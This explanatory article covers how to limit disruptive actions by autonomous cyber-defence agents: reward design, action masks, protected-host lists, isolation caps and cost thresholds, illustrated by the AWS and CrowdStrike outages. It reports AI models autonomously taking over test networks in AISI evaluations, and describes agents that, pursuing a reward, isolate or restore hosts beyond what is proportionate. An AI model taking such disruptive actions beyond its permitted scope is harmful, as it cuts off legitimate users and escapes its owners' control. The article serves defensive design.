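# Giving defensive cyber agents authority to take disruptive actions without causing harm

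## Defensive cyber agents and the harm their actions can do

A defensive cyber agent is software that observes a computer network and autonomously chooses and carries out actions to defend it. Some actions are mild, such as scanning a machine for malicious programs. Others are disruptive, meaning that they interrupt legitimate use, such as disconnecting a machine from the network, wiping and rebuilding it, blocking traffic or shutting down a service. For example, disconnecting a server that an attacker has taken over cuts off both the attacker and everyone who was working on it.

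In security, availability is the degree to which legitimate users can use a system when they need it. Many attacks, such as ransomware, target availability, so a defender who takes a system down by mistake can cause its owner much the same loss as an attack would. Collateral damage is the harm that a defensive action does to legitimate users, services or third parties.

Researchers mostly call the field autonomous cyber defence. In 2023 CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, surveyed it with the Alan Turing Institute in London and found that people used the term in markedly different ways. The two institutes defined it as systems that protect an organisation without direct human tasking and work out "safe, proportionate and effective courses of action" for themselves. They limited the definition to systems that act inside the organisation's own network, which rules out breaking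 into the attacker's machines in return. "Safe" and "proportionate" describe how these systems are meant to behave, but software that picks its own response and disconnects the wrong server is also a defensive cyber agent, and anyone granting such software authority has to worry about that kind of mistake.

### One intrusion, from first access to spread

At a hypothetical machine-parts distributor with three hundred staff, a clerk in accounts opens an attachment, which starts a program that gives an attacker remote control of her workstation. The workstation is a host, a term for any single computer on a network. The defender can remove the attacker, which means ending the attacker's processes while the host keeps running. The clerk may lose an open window or notice nothing. But removal can fail, because the attacker may already have planted a second program that restarts the first, or copied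 the clerk's password.

Restoring the host is more thorough. The defender returns it to a known clean state, usually by wiping and reinstalling it. The clerk has no workstation in the meantime and loses anything she had saved only there. A defender who wants to stop the attacker first and clean up later can isolate the host by cutting its network connections, so that neither the attacker nor users can reach it. The clerk's computer still works, but it can't open the payroll system, which is a serious problem on payday.

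Suppose nobody takes any of these actions. The attacker finds an IT administrator's password in the workstation's memory and uses it to log in to the file server. Disabling the administrator's account would now lock out the administrator and stop any overnight backup that runs under it. Blocking traffic between the office and the servers would halt the spread but cut three hundred people off from their shared files. The attacker then moves from the file server to the database of customer orders. Isolating the database server may save the data, but it also stops the warehouse, which delays drivers and customers who know nothing of the intrusion.

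All of this assumes that the defender is right about where the attacker is. Defenders work from alerts, and an administrator scanning the network for faulty printers produces much the same traffic as an intruder mapping it. An alert about a host that no attacker has compromised is a false positive, and so is an action based on it. If a defender isolates the order database because of the printer scan, it causes an outage even though there was no attack.

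### Rules that fire and agents that choose

Companies automated parts of this work long ago. An engineer writes a playbook with rules such as isolating a laptop and notifying the help desk if the antivirus software reports ransomware on it. Security orchestration, automation and response (SOAR) platforms run these playbooks. *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence* (Yazdinejad, Karimipour and Nathwani, 2026) distinguishes them from agents by who makes the decision. Fixed automation carries out an action that a person approved beforehand for that situation, while an agent assesses the situation and chooses among several permitted responses without a human authorising the choice at the time.

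By that test, a product with a machine-learning detector is not an agent if a fixed rule still dictates the response. A fixed rule can also cause harm. If a playbook isolates the order database on a false positive, it stops the warehouse just as an agent taking that action would. The difference is how much the person granting authority can know in advance. She can read every condition and consequence written into a playbook, but for an agent she approves a list of actions and some limits, and learns afterwards which action it picked.

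Developers build such agents in two main ways. One is reinforcement learning (RL), in which an agent learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. The other starts with a language model, already trained on a large amount of text and code, and gives it written instructions and tools for reading logs and issuing commands. Hicks, Bates and colleagues (2026) argue in *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* that RL's particular advantage is that it does not depend on prior human knowledge, since attackers often exploit system designers' assumptions. They base this claim on reasoning rather than test results, and recent language models have been more inventive, at least in attack, than it would suggest.

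The number of actions available to an agent probably matters more for oversight. An RL agent usually chooses from a short list of actions, and a cautious owner can remove some of them. A language-model agent with command-line access can attempt anything the command line permits, so someone has to define which actions it may take.

### How an agent learns to defend

Hicks and colleagues, who drew on a workshop of 25 specialists from universities, industry and government, describe the usual RL set-up. At each training step, the agent has an observation of the network, typically a row of numbers that may include one bit per host to show whether a detector has flagged it. The agent picks an action, such as scan, deny or restore. The network then moves to its next state, and the agent receives a new observation and a numerical reward, calculated by a formula called the reward function. Over many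 repetitions, the agent adjusts its policy, the learned rule it uses to choose an action from what it observes, to increase the total reward it can expect. Rewards further in the future usually count for less.

The numbers in the reward function matter a great deal. Hicks and colleagues give as an example −2 when an attacker compromises a host, −1 for restoring a host and +0.1 for making no intervention. Suppose that the −2 recurs at every step while the attacker holds the host, that a restore works at once, and that later rewards count in full. Over five steps the totals are:

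| | Leave the host alone | Restore it at the first step |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker controls the host | −9.5 | −0.6 |
| Host is clean | +0.5 | −0.6 |

A justified restore gains 8.9 points and a mistaken one loses 1.1. An agent trained on this formula will learn to restore hosts on fairly weak suspicion, because doing so raises its expected score. The formula also deducts the same single point for rebuilding the clerk's workstation as for rebuilding the order database.

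The agent's observation includes the detector's flag, which can be wrong, but not which row of the table applies. The agent therefore has to learn how far to trust the alerts from whatever mix of true and false alerts its designers put into training.

RL agents learn partly from their mistakes, and a mistake on a live network may cause an outage. Researchers therefore train and score them in simulated networks called cyber gyms. The CAGE challenges, a series of public competitions, use this approach. In a gym, the blue agent defends the network, the red agent attacks it, and green agents simulate ordinary users who send mail and open files.

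A blue agent trained against a red agent that always attacks in the same crude way will fail against a better attacker. Green agents matter as much, according to Hicks and colleagues, because without them a blue agent may learn to defend successfully while badly disrupting normal traffic. In a network with no users, shutting down the file server inconveniences nobody, so the agent has no reason to avoid it unless the designer has included a penalty in the reward.

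### The case for speed

The main reason to let software take disruptive actions on its own is that people may act too late. CSET's example is the wiper HermeticWiper, which Russia launched against Ukraine on the eve of its February 2022 invasion. Wipers make computers unusable by deleting software they need to start up. Engineers analysed HermeticWiper within hours and circulated signatures for detecting it, but the attackers were already inside the networks by then, and it was still disabling Ukrainian computers at least a month later.

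Attackers now have much more capable tools. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds simulated company networks and tests whether advanced models can break into them. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended network. AISI reported that it succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average.

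The institute then built a harder network, Zero Energy, with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that the two OpenAI models took over the network without human help in every completed run, 11 for GPT-6 Astra and 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) gives the model's medians as 15.4 hours and $168 in model usage, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

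Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that Zero Energy ran automated security controls, but no security team was monitoring the network or responding. The times therefore measure how long an attack takes when nobody interferes, and they don't show whether a defender of any kind would have caught the models. A setup error also gave the models more internal access at the start than AISI intended, roughly what an attacker with an existing foothold would have. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no real users. AISI had also switched off the cyber safeguards that OpenAI applies in public use.

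Fifteen hours also gives an analyst on shift who notices the intrusion plenty of time to disconnect a server. But if a company has nobody on duty from Friday evening to Monday morning, a median run by either model could finish over the weekend. The price of the attacks may matter more than their speed, because at $168 a run, a hundred would cost about $17,000 in model usage, and few organisations could find the staff to follow a hundred at once. So the result supports automated response mainly for unattended hours and for many simultaneous attacks.

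Yazdinejad and colleagues suggest that a smart grid might have to isolate a compromised substation within milliseconds to prevent cascading failures. They offer this as an illustration and don't support it with measurements from an attack. When the right response is that clear in advance, a fixed rule may work as well as an agent.

There are signs that faster attacks are now happening outside the laboratory. In November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). The agency said AI was making attackers faster and more persistent and cutting their costs, partly through cheap and capable open models, but that none of the weaknesses attackers exploited were new. In tests that AISI ran in 2025, open-weight models, which anyone can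 download and run, trailed the best models on cyber tasks by 6 to 10 months. The institute had measured a narrower gap by July 2026, although it cautioned that open models might not repeat the most recent jumps.

Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argued in September that defenders cannot use AI as freely as attackers do. An attacker's software can easily tell whether an exploit has worked. Defenders often have no such clear signal, and they work on the live systems they are trying to protect, where a patch can take down remote access for the whole staff. Chismon wrote that, to some board members, a botched defence that knocks out the company's IT would look much like a successful attack. He concluded that a human has to weigh each action and answer for it (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*).

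His objection does not refute the argument from speed. Faster attacks are a good reason to want a defender that can act unsupervised at three in the morning, but they are not evidence of how often that defender would disconnect the wrong machine.

### What organisations run in 2026

A 2023 CSET survey found no autonomous cyber defence system in operational use. Three years later, Yazdinejad and colleagues report that current systems are highly automated but have very little agency. These systems follow rules and playbooks at machine speed. A playbook may isolate a laptop or disable an account without anyone approving that particular case, or its owner may set it to wait for confirmation. Either way, a person chose the response when writing the rule. Some newer products adapt their response to context within tight limits. Systems that select their own responses without real-time human intervention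 remain "largely conceptual or early stage", and operators of critical infrastructure constrain their systems especially tightly.

Research agents are very different from these products. They choose their own actions, but mostly on simulated networks, with few actions available and few facts about each host. CSET judged in 2023 that the agents of the time handled fewer variables than the RL systems that play Go or video games. Simulated training environments have improved since, but Hicks and colleagues still list accurate simulation of the real network among the field's core challenges. Most operational experience of automated disruption therefore comes from systems that follow rules, not from agents that choose.

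The British government wants to close that gap. NCSC's *Cyber Shield* (2026) describes a national programme to build agentic detection, analysis and response. In July, Computer Weekly reported the agency's vision of red agents that look for weaknesses and blue agents that defend against them, without necessarily needing a human to intervene. This is still a plan. Chismon, whose agency is building Cyber Shield, said in September that organisations could not yet rely on agentic defence and advised them to begin with low-risk uses, such as having AI summarise threat intelligence for human analysts.

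## Choosing which actions the agent may take

Chismon advises starting with low-risk uses, but the owner has to work out which uses those are. An action that does little harm on a clerk's workstation can be ruinous on an order database, so the owner has to rate the risk of each action on each kind of host.

How much harm an action can do depends mostly on what it interrupts, how many people and systems rely on the target, how quickly someone can undo it, and what it permanently destroys. The table grades nine common actions for an ordinary office network. The grades are based on judgement rather than measurement, and several would be higher for a hospital or a factory.

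| Action | What it interrupts | Who depends on the target | Time to undo | Permanent loss | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor (read logs, scan) | Almost nothing, though a heavy scan can slow a host | The host's users | Seconds | None | Low |
| Decoy (plant a fake server or file as a lure) | Nothing real | Nobody | Minutes | None | Low |
| Remove | One program | One user, or many on a server | Seconds to minutes | Unsaved work, traces in memory | Low; medium on a server |
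| Disable account | One person's access, or every job that runs under the account | One person, or a whole department | Seconds, plus rerunning failed jobs | Work missed meanwhile, such as a backup | Medium; high for administrators |
| Block traffic | The chosen connections | Two hosts, or a whole site | Seconds to minutes | Refused transactions | Medium; high for a broad rule |
| Isolate | Everything the host does over the network | Everyone who uses the host | Minutes remotely, hours if someone has to visit | Refused transactions | Medium; high on a server |
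| Patch (install a fix for a weakness) | The service while it restarts, longer if the fix is faulty | Everyone who uses the service | Minutes to hours | Usually none | Medium; high on a server |
| Shut down | The whole host | Everyone who uses the host | Minutes, if it starts cleanly | Unsaved work, everything in memory | High |
| Restore | The whole host | Everyone who uses the host | Hours, and impossible without a copy of the old disk | Local files and evidence | High |

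Permanent loss deserves extra weight because nobody can correct it afterwards. The *Ransomware Response Checklist* from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, tells victims to disconnect affected machines and to power them down only if they can't disconnect them. Powering down wipes volatile memory, which CISA warns may hold evidence of the attack. The checklist also recommends copying the disk and memory of a sample of affected machines. An owner can require the agent to save such a copy before it restores a machine.

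Restoring a system also involves more than reinstalling it. SecurityWeek's *Incident Response*, which summarises a CISA playbook, lists reinstalling systems, applying patches, resetting passwords, reconnecting and testing. If the agent's restore action only reinstalls the system, the host comes back with the same weakness and the same stolen password.

D3FEND, a public catalogue of defensive techniques, has seven groups: model, detect, deceive, harden, isolate, evict and restore. The first three are mild actions that interrupt hardly anyone, so an owner can allow them freely. The *ARCD Track 1 Newsletter* from Frazer-Nash, the engineering firm that led part of a British military programme on autonomous cyber defence, reports several projects on deception, including fake databases written by language models. Modelling, detecting and deceiving may slow an attacker down, but they won't get the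 attacker off a host.

### Adding isolation to a simulated network

Much of the research on trained defenders uses one small simulation, the version of CybORG for the second CAGE challenge. *Autonomous Network Defence using Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes its network of nine user machines and four servers, on which a defender can analyse a host's processes, terminate malicious ones or restore the host. In the standard version, the defender can also use decoys but can't isolate anything. In *Towards Production-Worthy Simulation for Autonomous Cyber Operations*, Tholl, Rivest and colleagues (2025) added Patch, Isolate and Unisolate, three actions that human operators have.

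Each host has a score, which is the probability that an attempt to exploit it fails. The score starts at 0. Each Patch adds 0.3, and each attempted exploit subtracts 0.35. If the agent patches a host twice, the next attempt fails 60% of the time, and the one after that 25% of the time. A real patch closes a particular weakness and doesn't wear off, but the falling score roughly represents an attacker who keeps looking for other ways in.

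While Isolate is in force on a host, the attacker can't scan it, exploit it, gain higher privileges on it or use it to reach other hosts. But the attacker's existing session remains, so the attack can resume from that host as soon as the agent reconnects it, unless the agent has first used Remove or Restore.

Tholl and colleagues penalized the agent 0.2 points for isolating a user machine, 0.4 for an enterprise server and 0.5 for the operational server, which is the attacker's final target. They set no comparable penalty for patching, although patching a live server often requires a restart. The penalty for isolating the most important server in the network is also only two and a half times the penalty for isolating one person's workstation, and an agent trained on that ratio would badly undervalue a login server that thousands of people need. The attacker's final move, disrupting the operational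 server, fails while that server is isolated, so the agent can accept a 0.5-point penalty to prevent the attack by disrupting the server's service itself.

They removed the decoy actions, reasoning that decoys have less impact than Remove or Restore and work better if someone sets them up beforehand. They also removed Monitor, because the simulation already runs it after every step. These choices are sensible for training efficiency, but they leave Analyse as the agent's only action that interrupts nobody.

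The trained agent earned about the same average reward over ten runs in the modified gym as in the original. This shows that an agent can still learn with the extra actions available. It doesn't show whether the agent used isolation sparingly, because the study doesn't report how many hosts the agent isolated, which ones, or for how long. In a follow-up, *Distilling Knowledge from Large Language Models into Lightweight Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Tholl, Rivest and colleagues (2026) accept that a single reward number hides the agent's underlying behaviour and "may not fully capture optimal defensive behavior".

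### Fine-grained and coarse actions

An owner also has to decide how precise each action should be. An action can be fine-grained, such as "block file-sharing traffic from this server to the accounts office", or coarse, such as "contain the threat in this part of the network". Fine-grained actions can do less damage because they leave other work alone, but there are many more of them. Nine actions on 20,000 hosts make 180,000 choices, before counting which connections to block. Hicks and colleagues warn that a long list makes a good policy harder to learn, while coarse actions can take away decisions that the agent needs to make. They advise starting with coarse actions and adding detail in stages, checking each action against what operators do in practice.

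*Towards a Generalisable Cyber Defence Agent for Real-World Computer Networks* (2025) presents TERLA, an agent that picks from a short, fixed list of coarse actions. Each action describes a kind of host in one part of the network, and separate software finds the first host there that fits the description. Hosts with alerts for both malicious processes and malicious network activity rank as the most compromised, followed by those with only process alerts, then those with only network alerts. The list stays the same length however large the network grows, and the agent can't choose an invalid target.

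TERLA ranks machines using only intrusion alerts. If the order database and a spare laptop have the same alerts, TERLA acts on whichever comes first in the list. Someone reviewing its permissions would be approving a description of the target without knowing which machine will match it. A reasonable compromise is to use coarse actions for workstations, which are numerous and much alike, and fine-grained actions for the few servers where a narrow block could replace full isolation.

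### Permissions and protected hosts

Suppose a retail company has 20,000 hosts: 18,400 workstations, 1,560 ordinary servers and 40 servers that it can't trade without, including the login, payment and backup servers. It wants an agent to isolate compromised hosts at night. Telling the agent to be careful would be a weak limit on what it does.

Tholl, Rivest and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Integration with Reinforcement Learning to Augment Decision-Making*, used a language model to advise a defender in CybORG. Despite explicit instructions, the model often put hosts with "enterprise" in their names ahead of the more important operational server. When the researchers replaced the names with neutral labels, it favoured whichever hosts came first in the prompt. The model was small, with eight billion parameters, and current ones follow instructions better. But a better model wouldn't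 fix another weakness in the set-up. If the software found no valid action in the model's answer, it chose the valid action with the most similar wording. In a separate test, the same similarity measure gave a high score to "Allow Enterprise1" when the right answer was "Restore Operation1". On a live network, the software should take no action when it can't read the model's answer.

Limits enforced outside the agent are firmer. Under least privilege, the agent's account has only the permissions its listed actions need. If the account can't shut down servers, faulty reasoning or malicious instructions can't make the agent do so unless someone finds a way around the permission system. The restriction has to apply to whatever carries out the action. In *Ask the Expert* (2026), a language model that advises a learning agent during training can suggest only a small set of repairs. This keeps the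 advice simple but doesn't limit the agent, which can still take its full range of actions.

Under least privilege, an agent can still misuse the permissions it needs. The permission to isolate one infected laptop usually covers all 18,400 workstations. The permission to edit firewall rules, which the agent needs to block a single connection, also lets it cut off a warehouse.

A protected-asset list bars the agent from acting on the systems where disruption would do the most harm. The retail company's list covers the 40 essential servers. Writing such a list by hand is slow, and networks change, so the British programme funded a tool called CACTI. According to Frazer-Nash, CACTI classifies network addresses as critical or not from patterns in their traffic. It could still miss a machine that has little traffic but matters once a month, such as the one that runs payroll.

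Protecting some hosts from isolation also gives the attacker a place to keep attacking from. Suppose the attacker gets into a protected backup server, which connects to nearly every host to copy its files, and uses it to take over 20 workstations an hour. The agent correctly isolates each workstation, disconnecting 160 between midnight and eight in the morning. The harm to staff grows, but the attack continues because the agent may not isolate the backup server.

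The company can shrink this refuge by forbidding only particular actions on the 40 servers. The agent could still watch a backup server, wake an engineer, and block every connection from the server to workstations except the one that carries backups. An attacker might use the backup connection, but it is a much smaller opening than a server the agent has to ignore.

### Masks that depend on the situation

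A protected list is the same at every moment, while an action mask makes an action unavailable only in certain states. Wilson, Holmes and colleagues (2024), in *Applying Action Masking and Curriculum Learning Techniques to Improve Data Efficiency*, tested masks on a simulated ship's control system, covering propulsion and chilled water. At each step the agent could contain a component, eradicate an infection, recover a component or wait. With advice from a security expert, they set these rules:

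- With no alert on a component, the agent can't contain it or eradicate anything on it.
- It can't contain a component twice.
- It can't eradicate or recover before containing.
- While an action is in progress on a component, it can't start another there.
- It can't recover a critical component that is still online.

The software applies the mask by adding a very large negative number to each forbidden action's score, which makes the probability of choosing that action practically zero.

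In the hardest setting, with false alerts, missed infections, delays and actions that sometimes failed, masks raised the average score from −2.791 to −0.743. A fixed set of rules based on standard incident guidance scored −1.895. Combining masks with training that started easy and grew harder raised the score to 0.137. The scores mainly reflect whether the agent cleared the infection before losing the critical components, so they don't measure needless interruptions. Still, they show that restricting an agent's actions needn't make it a worse defender, since it spends less of its training on pointless moves.

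The mask that requires an alert depends on the alerts being accurate. In that hardest setting, each component had a 3% chance of a false alert at every step. If those chances are independent, a healthy component has a 78% chance of at least one false alert in a full episode of 50 steps, and each one makes containment available again. The detector also had a 25% chance of missing an infected component at each step, and without an alert the agent couldn't contain it, however suspicious the rest of the network looked. Wilson and colleagues warn that an agent trained with masks needs the same masks when it goes into service. A separate check just before the action runs would guard against somebody forgetting to install them.

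### Caps on how many hosts the agent can isolate

None of these limits stops a long run of individually permitted mistakes. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes one that happened in Amazon's cloud on 20 October 2025. Automated health checks began to fail on healthy equipment because new machines were going into service before their network settings had reached them. The automation then removed capacity from load balancers, which distribute traffic among servers. AWS's monitoring detected the problem at 6:52 a.m., and engineers turned off the automatic removal at 9:36. This was ordinary maintenance software, but a defensive agent that isolates hosts on false alerts would fail in much the same way. AWS said it would add a "velocity control mechanism" to limit how much capacity a single load balancer can remove.

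The retail company sets its own cap at 20 isolations an hour. Suppose a faulty detection rule flags 3,000 healthy laptops at midnight. Without the cap, the agent could disconnect all of them before anyone woke up. With it, 160 people arrive at eight to find their laptops disconnected, which is bad but manageable.

The same cap holds the agent back in a real attack. Say that compromised hosts multiply by *g* each hour, after which the agent isolates up to *C* of them, always correctly. If *N* hosts are compromised now, *gN* − *C* will be compromised and still connected an hour later. The agent gains ground only if *N* is smaller than *C*/(*g* − 1). With a cap of 20 and numbers that double every hour, the threshold is 20 hosts:

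| Compromised at midnight | After 1 hour | After 2 hours | After 8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 30 | 40 | 60 | 2,580 |

Raising the cap to 200 would let the agent contain an outbreak of up to 200 hosts, but the faulty detection rule would then disconnect 1,600 laptops by morning. The right cap depends on how often outbreaks and faulty rules each occur, and on how quickly the agent can reach someone authorized to lift the cap.

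A cap also forces the agent to isolate hosts piecemeal. CISA advises coordinating isolation because attackers who notice the response may move to other machines to keep their access, or release ransomware widely before the network goes offline. An attacker who knows about the cap could also trigger false alerts until the agent reaches it. Reaching the cap should therefore raise a separate alarm.

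A limit on the number of hosts also counts twenty laptops the same as twenty database servers, so the company adds a second limit of two servers an hour. The agent could still isolate the one server that everything else turns out to depend on.

### Dependency checks

A dependency check looks up what relies on a host before the agent acts on it. At the retail company, the agent would find out which services run on a server, whether a second server can take over, and how many people are using it. The British programme also produced a tool that models which military missions depend on which network assets. A dependency check can only use connections that someone has recorded or a tool has observed, so it will miss the spreadsheet on a manager's desktop that the night shift uses to plan deliveries.

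Before restoring a server, an agent should also confirm that the clean copy exists, that it can read the copy and that the rebuilding system is running. During the AWS outage, the company's Redshift database service tried to replace host machines whose credentials had expired when AWS couldn't start new machines. The replacements stalled and left the affected databases unavailable, and staff didn't finish restoring them until early the next day.

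Even a correct check can go out of date. The AWS outage began when a program confirmed that its plan for directing traffic was newer than the one in use, then met long delays before applying it. During the delay, another copy of the program installed a more recent plan. The slow program overwrote it with the old one, which a clean-up process then deleted, leaving the service with no network addresses. A defensive agent runs the same risk if it confirms that a backup server is working, waits in a queue, and isolates the main server after the backup has failed. Repeating the check immediately before the action reduces this risk but can't eliminate it.

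### What the CrowdStrike outage adds

These limits all apply to actions the agent chooses, but a defensive product can also do harm through a fault in its own software. CrowdStrike's Falcon caused enormous damage this way on 19 July 2024. Falcon watches for attacks by running inside the kernel, the core of the operating system, where a fault can crash the whole machine. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that a new detection rule made the software look for a 21st piece of data when it had received only 20. The software read past the end of the list, and Windows crashed.

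Several checks had missed the mismatch. Earlier tests accepted any value in the 21st position, so nothing tried to read it. The program that validated new rules was written on the wrong assumption that all 21 values would be there. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) says the company released the rule partly because it trusted that program and because four earlier rules of the same type had worked.

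CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. By then it had affected about 8.5 million Windows devices, according to Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024). That was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many of them ran critical services. For *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (2025), Tully, Rao and colleagues scanned hospital systems from the internet and detected disruptions at 759 of the 2,232 US hospitals for which they had data. They classed 239 of the 1,098 services that went down as patient-facing, including systems for viewing scans and monitoring fetuses. Most services recovered within six hours, but about 8% were out for more than two days. Because the researchers only observed the systems from outside, they couldn't rule out that some hospitals had kept working by other means.

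The outage shows how far a fault can spread when identical, highly privileged software runs on every host. It also shows that withdrawing a bad instruction doesn't necessarily undo its effects, since staff had to repair each crashed computer by hand. Staff would face similar work if an agent isolated a host so completely that the host could no longer receive the order to reconnect. The outage gives no evidence of how often an agent would misjudge an alert, because no agent chose these machines as targets.

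The retail company's cap would not have helped here, because the agent would have isolated nothing. The company needs a separate limit on changes to the agent itself, including new detection rules and newly trained policies. CrowdStrike now releases detection rules to a small group of machines and monitors them before moving to larger groups. It also lets customers choose when and where updates arrive. The retail company could try each new policy on 200 workstations for a day before it reaches the other 19,800 hosts. Most of the network would go without the newest protection that day, and the trial won't reveal failures that occur only on other days, such as payday.

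## Deciding when an action costs less than the attack

Permissions, caps and protected lists limit what an agent can do. Within those limits, the agent still has to decide whether an alert about a particular host justifies disrupting that host.

Let *p* be the probability that an attacker has compromised the host, *e* the chance that the action works, *L* the loss that a working action averts, and *C* the cost of the disruption, which depends on the action and the host. If the agent does nothing, the company can expect to lose *p* × *L*. If the agent acts, the company pays *C* whether or not there was an attack, and it still loses *L* if the attack was real and the action failed. Acting is therefore cheaper when *C* + *p*(1 − *e*)*L* is less than *pL*, which simplifies to:

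*p* × *e* × *L* > *C*

The lowest probability at which the action is worth taking is therefore *C*/(*e* × *L*). If *C* is larger than *e* × *L*, this threshold exceeds 100% and the action is never worth taking, however certain the agent is. *L* excludes harm the attacker has already done, since isolating a host doesn't bring back stolen files.

### Why most alerts are false

In the earlier example of a retail company with 20,000 hosts, suppose attackers compromise 2 hosts in a day. The company's detector flags 95% of compromised hosts and 0.1% of clean ones. All these figures are invented. The company can expect 1.9 true alerts and 20 false ones, so under 9% of its roughly 22 alerts are real. Most alerts are false, despite the low false positive rate, because there are 9,999 clean hosts for every compromised one.

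Suppose that *e* × *L* is $100,000. Isolating a workstation costs $2,000, so the threshold is 2% and a single alert is enough to justify it. If all 22 alerts concern workstations, isolating those workstations costs about $44,000 and averts about $190,000 of losses. Isolating a server costs $50,000, which raises the threshold to 50%, far higher than the same alert can meet.

An attack on a server may do more damage than an attack on a workstation. If isolating the server would avert more than about $576,000 in damage, a single alert would justify it. An owner who estimates the cost of disruption for each host but uses the same *L* for all of them will leave the most valuable servers exposed.

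Catching more attacks would barely help with the server decision. A detector that caught every compromised host would raise the share of alerts that are real to only 9.1%, while one with a tenth as many false positives would raise it to 49%.

An agent can also skip the calculation and act on every alert. In *Learning automated defense strategies using graph-based cyber attack simulations* (2023), Nyberg and Johnson compared that rule with an RL-trained defender in a small simulation, where the defender lost a point per step for each defence it kept on. They varied how often the detector raised false alerts and missed real attacks. Averaged over all the combinations, the trained defender scored −50, the act-on-every-alert rule −73 and a defender that acted at random −72. Those averages include detectors that were wrong most of the time, which no company would keep. In the paper's three larger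 simulations, acting on every alert beat the trained defender.

### False alarms that arrive together

The 9% figure is safe to use only if false alarms are independent. Suppose the company wants a second detector, with the same error rates, to confirm an alert before the agent isolates a server. If the two detectors err independently, two alerts about the same host mean a 99% chance of compromise, which easily justifies spending $50,000. But detectors often react to the same innocent behaviour, such as an administrator's scan for faulty printers. If the second detector also flags half of the clean hosts that the first one flagged, the chance of compromise is only 15%, and isolating the server loses money on average.

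False alarms also cluster in time. A rate of 0.1% could mean 20 false alerts every day, or none for 99 days and 2,000 on the hundredth, after a faulty update to the detection rules. In the second case, an agent that assumes 9% of alerts are real would be wrong every day. On the quiet days every alert is real, but the agent would leave a compromised server connected. On the bad day fewer than 1 alert in 1,000 is real, and isolating 2,000 workstations would cost $4 million to avert $190,000 of losses. The true cost would probably be higher, because employees couldn't borrow laptops from colleagues who were also offline.

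A sudden jump in alerts can come from a real outbreak or from false alarms. The agent needs other information to tell which, such as whether the alerts began just after a rule update. Without that information, the company has to rely on its cap.

### A published threshold

Hossain and Calboreanu (2026), in *From Reconnaissance to Response*, calculated how likely an attack must be before containment costs less than the expected damage. Their example was MGM Resorts, a casino company that attackers hit in September 2023. They multiplied an expected loss of $92.58 million by a 73.9% chance that the attacker succeeds, then divided the $15 million cost of containment by the result to get a threshold of 21.9%. They put the chance of a serious attack on any given day at 2%, and assumed a detector that catches 90% of attacks with a 3% false positive rate. One alert would then raise the probability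 of an attack to 38%, which is above the threshold and enough to trigger isolation.

They implicitly set *e*, the chance that containment works, at 100%, so the 73.9% is not *e*. Their annual loss estimate already includes the attacker's chance of success, so the formula counts that chance twice.

The containment cost is a bigger problem. Hossain and Calboreanu took the $15 million from the estimated ransom that Caesars Entertainment, another casino company, paid that year, not from the cost of disconnecting systems. MGM did shut down its own systems, and they attribute losses of over $100 million to that shutdown. If containment costs $45 million, their threshold rises to 65.7%. Above about $68 million, the company should never isolate itself under their formula. An owner using this kind of formula should therefore first find out how much an hour without each important system costs.

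### Waiting for more evidence

The agent doesn't have to choose between acting now and never acting. It can scan the host first, which makes a mistake less likely but gives the attacker more time. Say that an hour-long scan finds 95% of compromises and wrongly reports 1% of clean hosts, and that the attacker does enough damage in that hour to cut *e* × *L* from $100,000 to $80,000. After a single alert, the expected gains are:

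| | $2,000 workstation | $50,000 server |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | $0 | $0 |
| Isolate now | +$6,700 | −$41,300 |
| Scan, then isolate if the scan finds a compromise | +$6,400 | +$2,000 |

Isolating the workstation costs little enough to do at once. Isolating the server at once has a large expected loss, but isolating it after the scan has a small expected gain. That gain would disappear if the attacker could do $45,000 of damage in the hour. Waiting for a person's approval also gives the attacker time to do damage.

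*Intrusion Prevention through Optimal Stopping* (Hammar and Stadler, 2021) treats the decision as an optimal stopping problem, which means choosing the best moment to act as a situation changes. Every 30 seconds, the defender uses the number of alerts and login attempts to update its estimate of the probability that an intrusion is under way. It can take three actions, always in this order: revoke users' certificates, block suspicious addresses, and block all traffic from outside, which stops the service along with any attack.

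The best policy is provably a set of thresholds on the defender's belief that an intrusion is under way. The defender acts when its belief reaches a threshold, and the threshold for the last action is at least as high as those for the earlier ones. The proof assumes that higher alert counts are stronger evidence of an intrusion, which roughly held in the measured data. Three thresholds are much easier for an owner to read and adjust than a neural network.

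Hammar and Stadler tested the trained policies on a software copy of a 31-device network against three scripted attackers. The policies stopped nearly every intrusion, rarely acted before one began, and scored far better than a policy of acting on every alert. They did worse against the two quieter attackers, whose alerts looked much like those from normal traffic.

Real attackers don't follow a script, so a later study, *Learning Near-Optimal Intrusion Responses Against Dynamic Attackers* (Hammar and Stadler, 2023), let the attacker see the defender's alerts and choose when to start and stop. The defender now had seven actions. Intrusions lasted almost no time against a defender that acted on any alert, but only because that defender had usually used up all its actions, including blocking all outside traffic, before an intrusion began. It also blocked the most customer traffic, so choosing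 a defender by intrusion length alone would have meant choosing the worst one.

The trained defender held intrusions to an average of two steps, or about a minute, compared with three steps for Snort, a widely used intrusion prevention system. It blocked slightly more customer traffic than Snort. For safety reasons, the researchers didn't test it on a live network.

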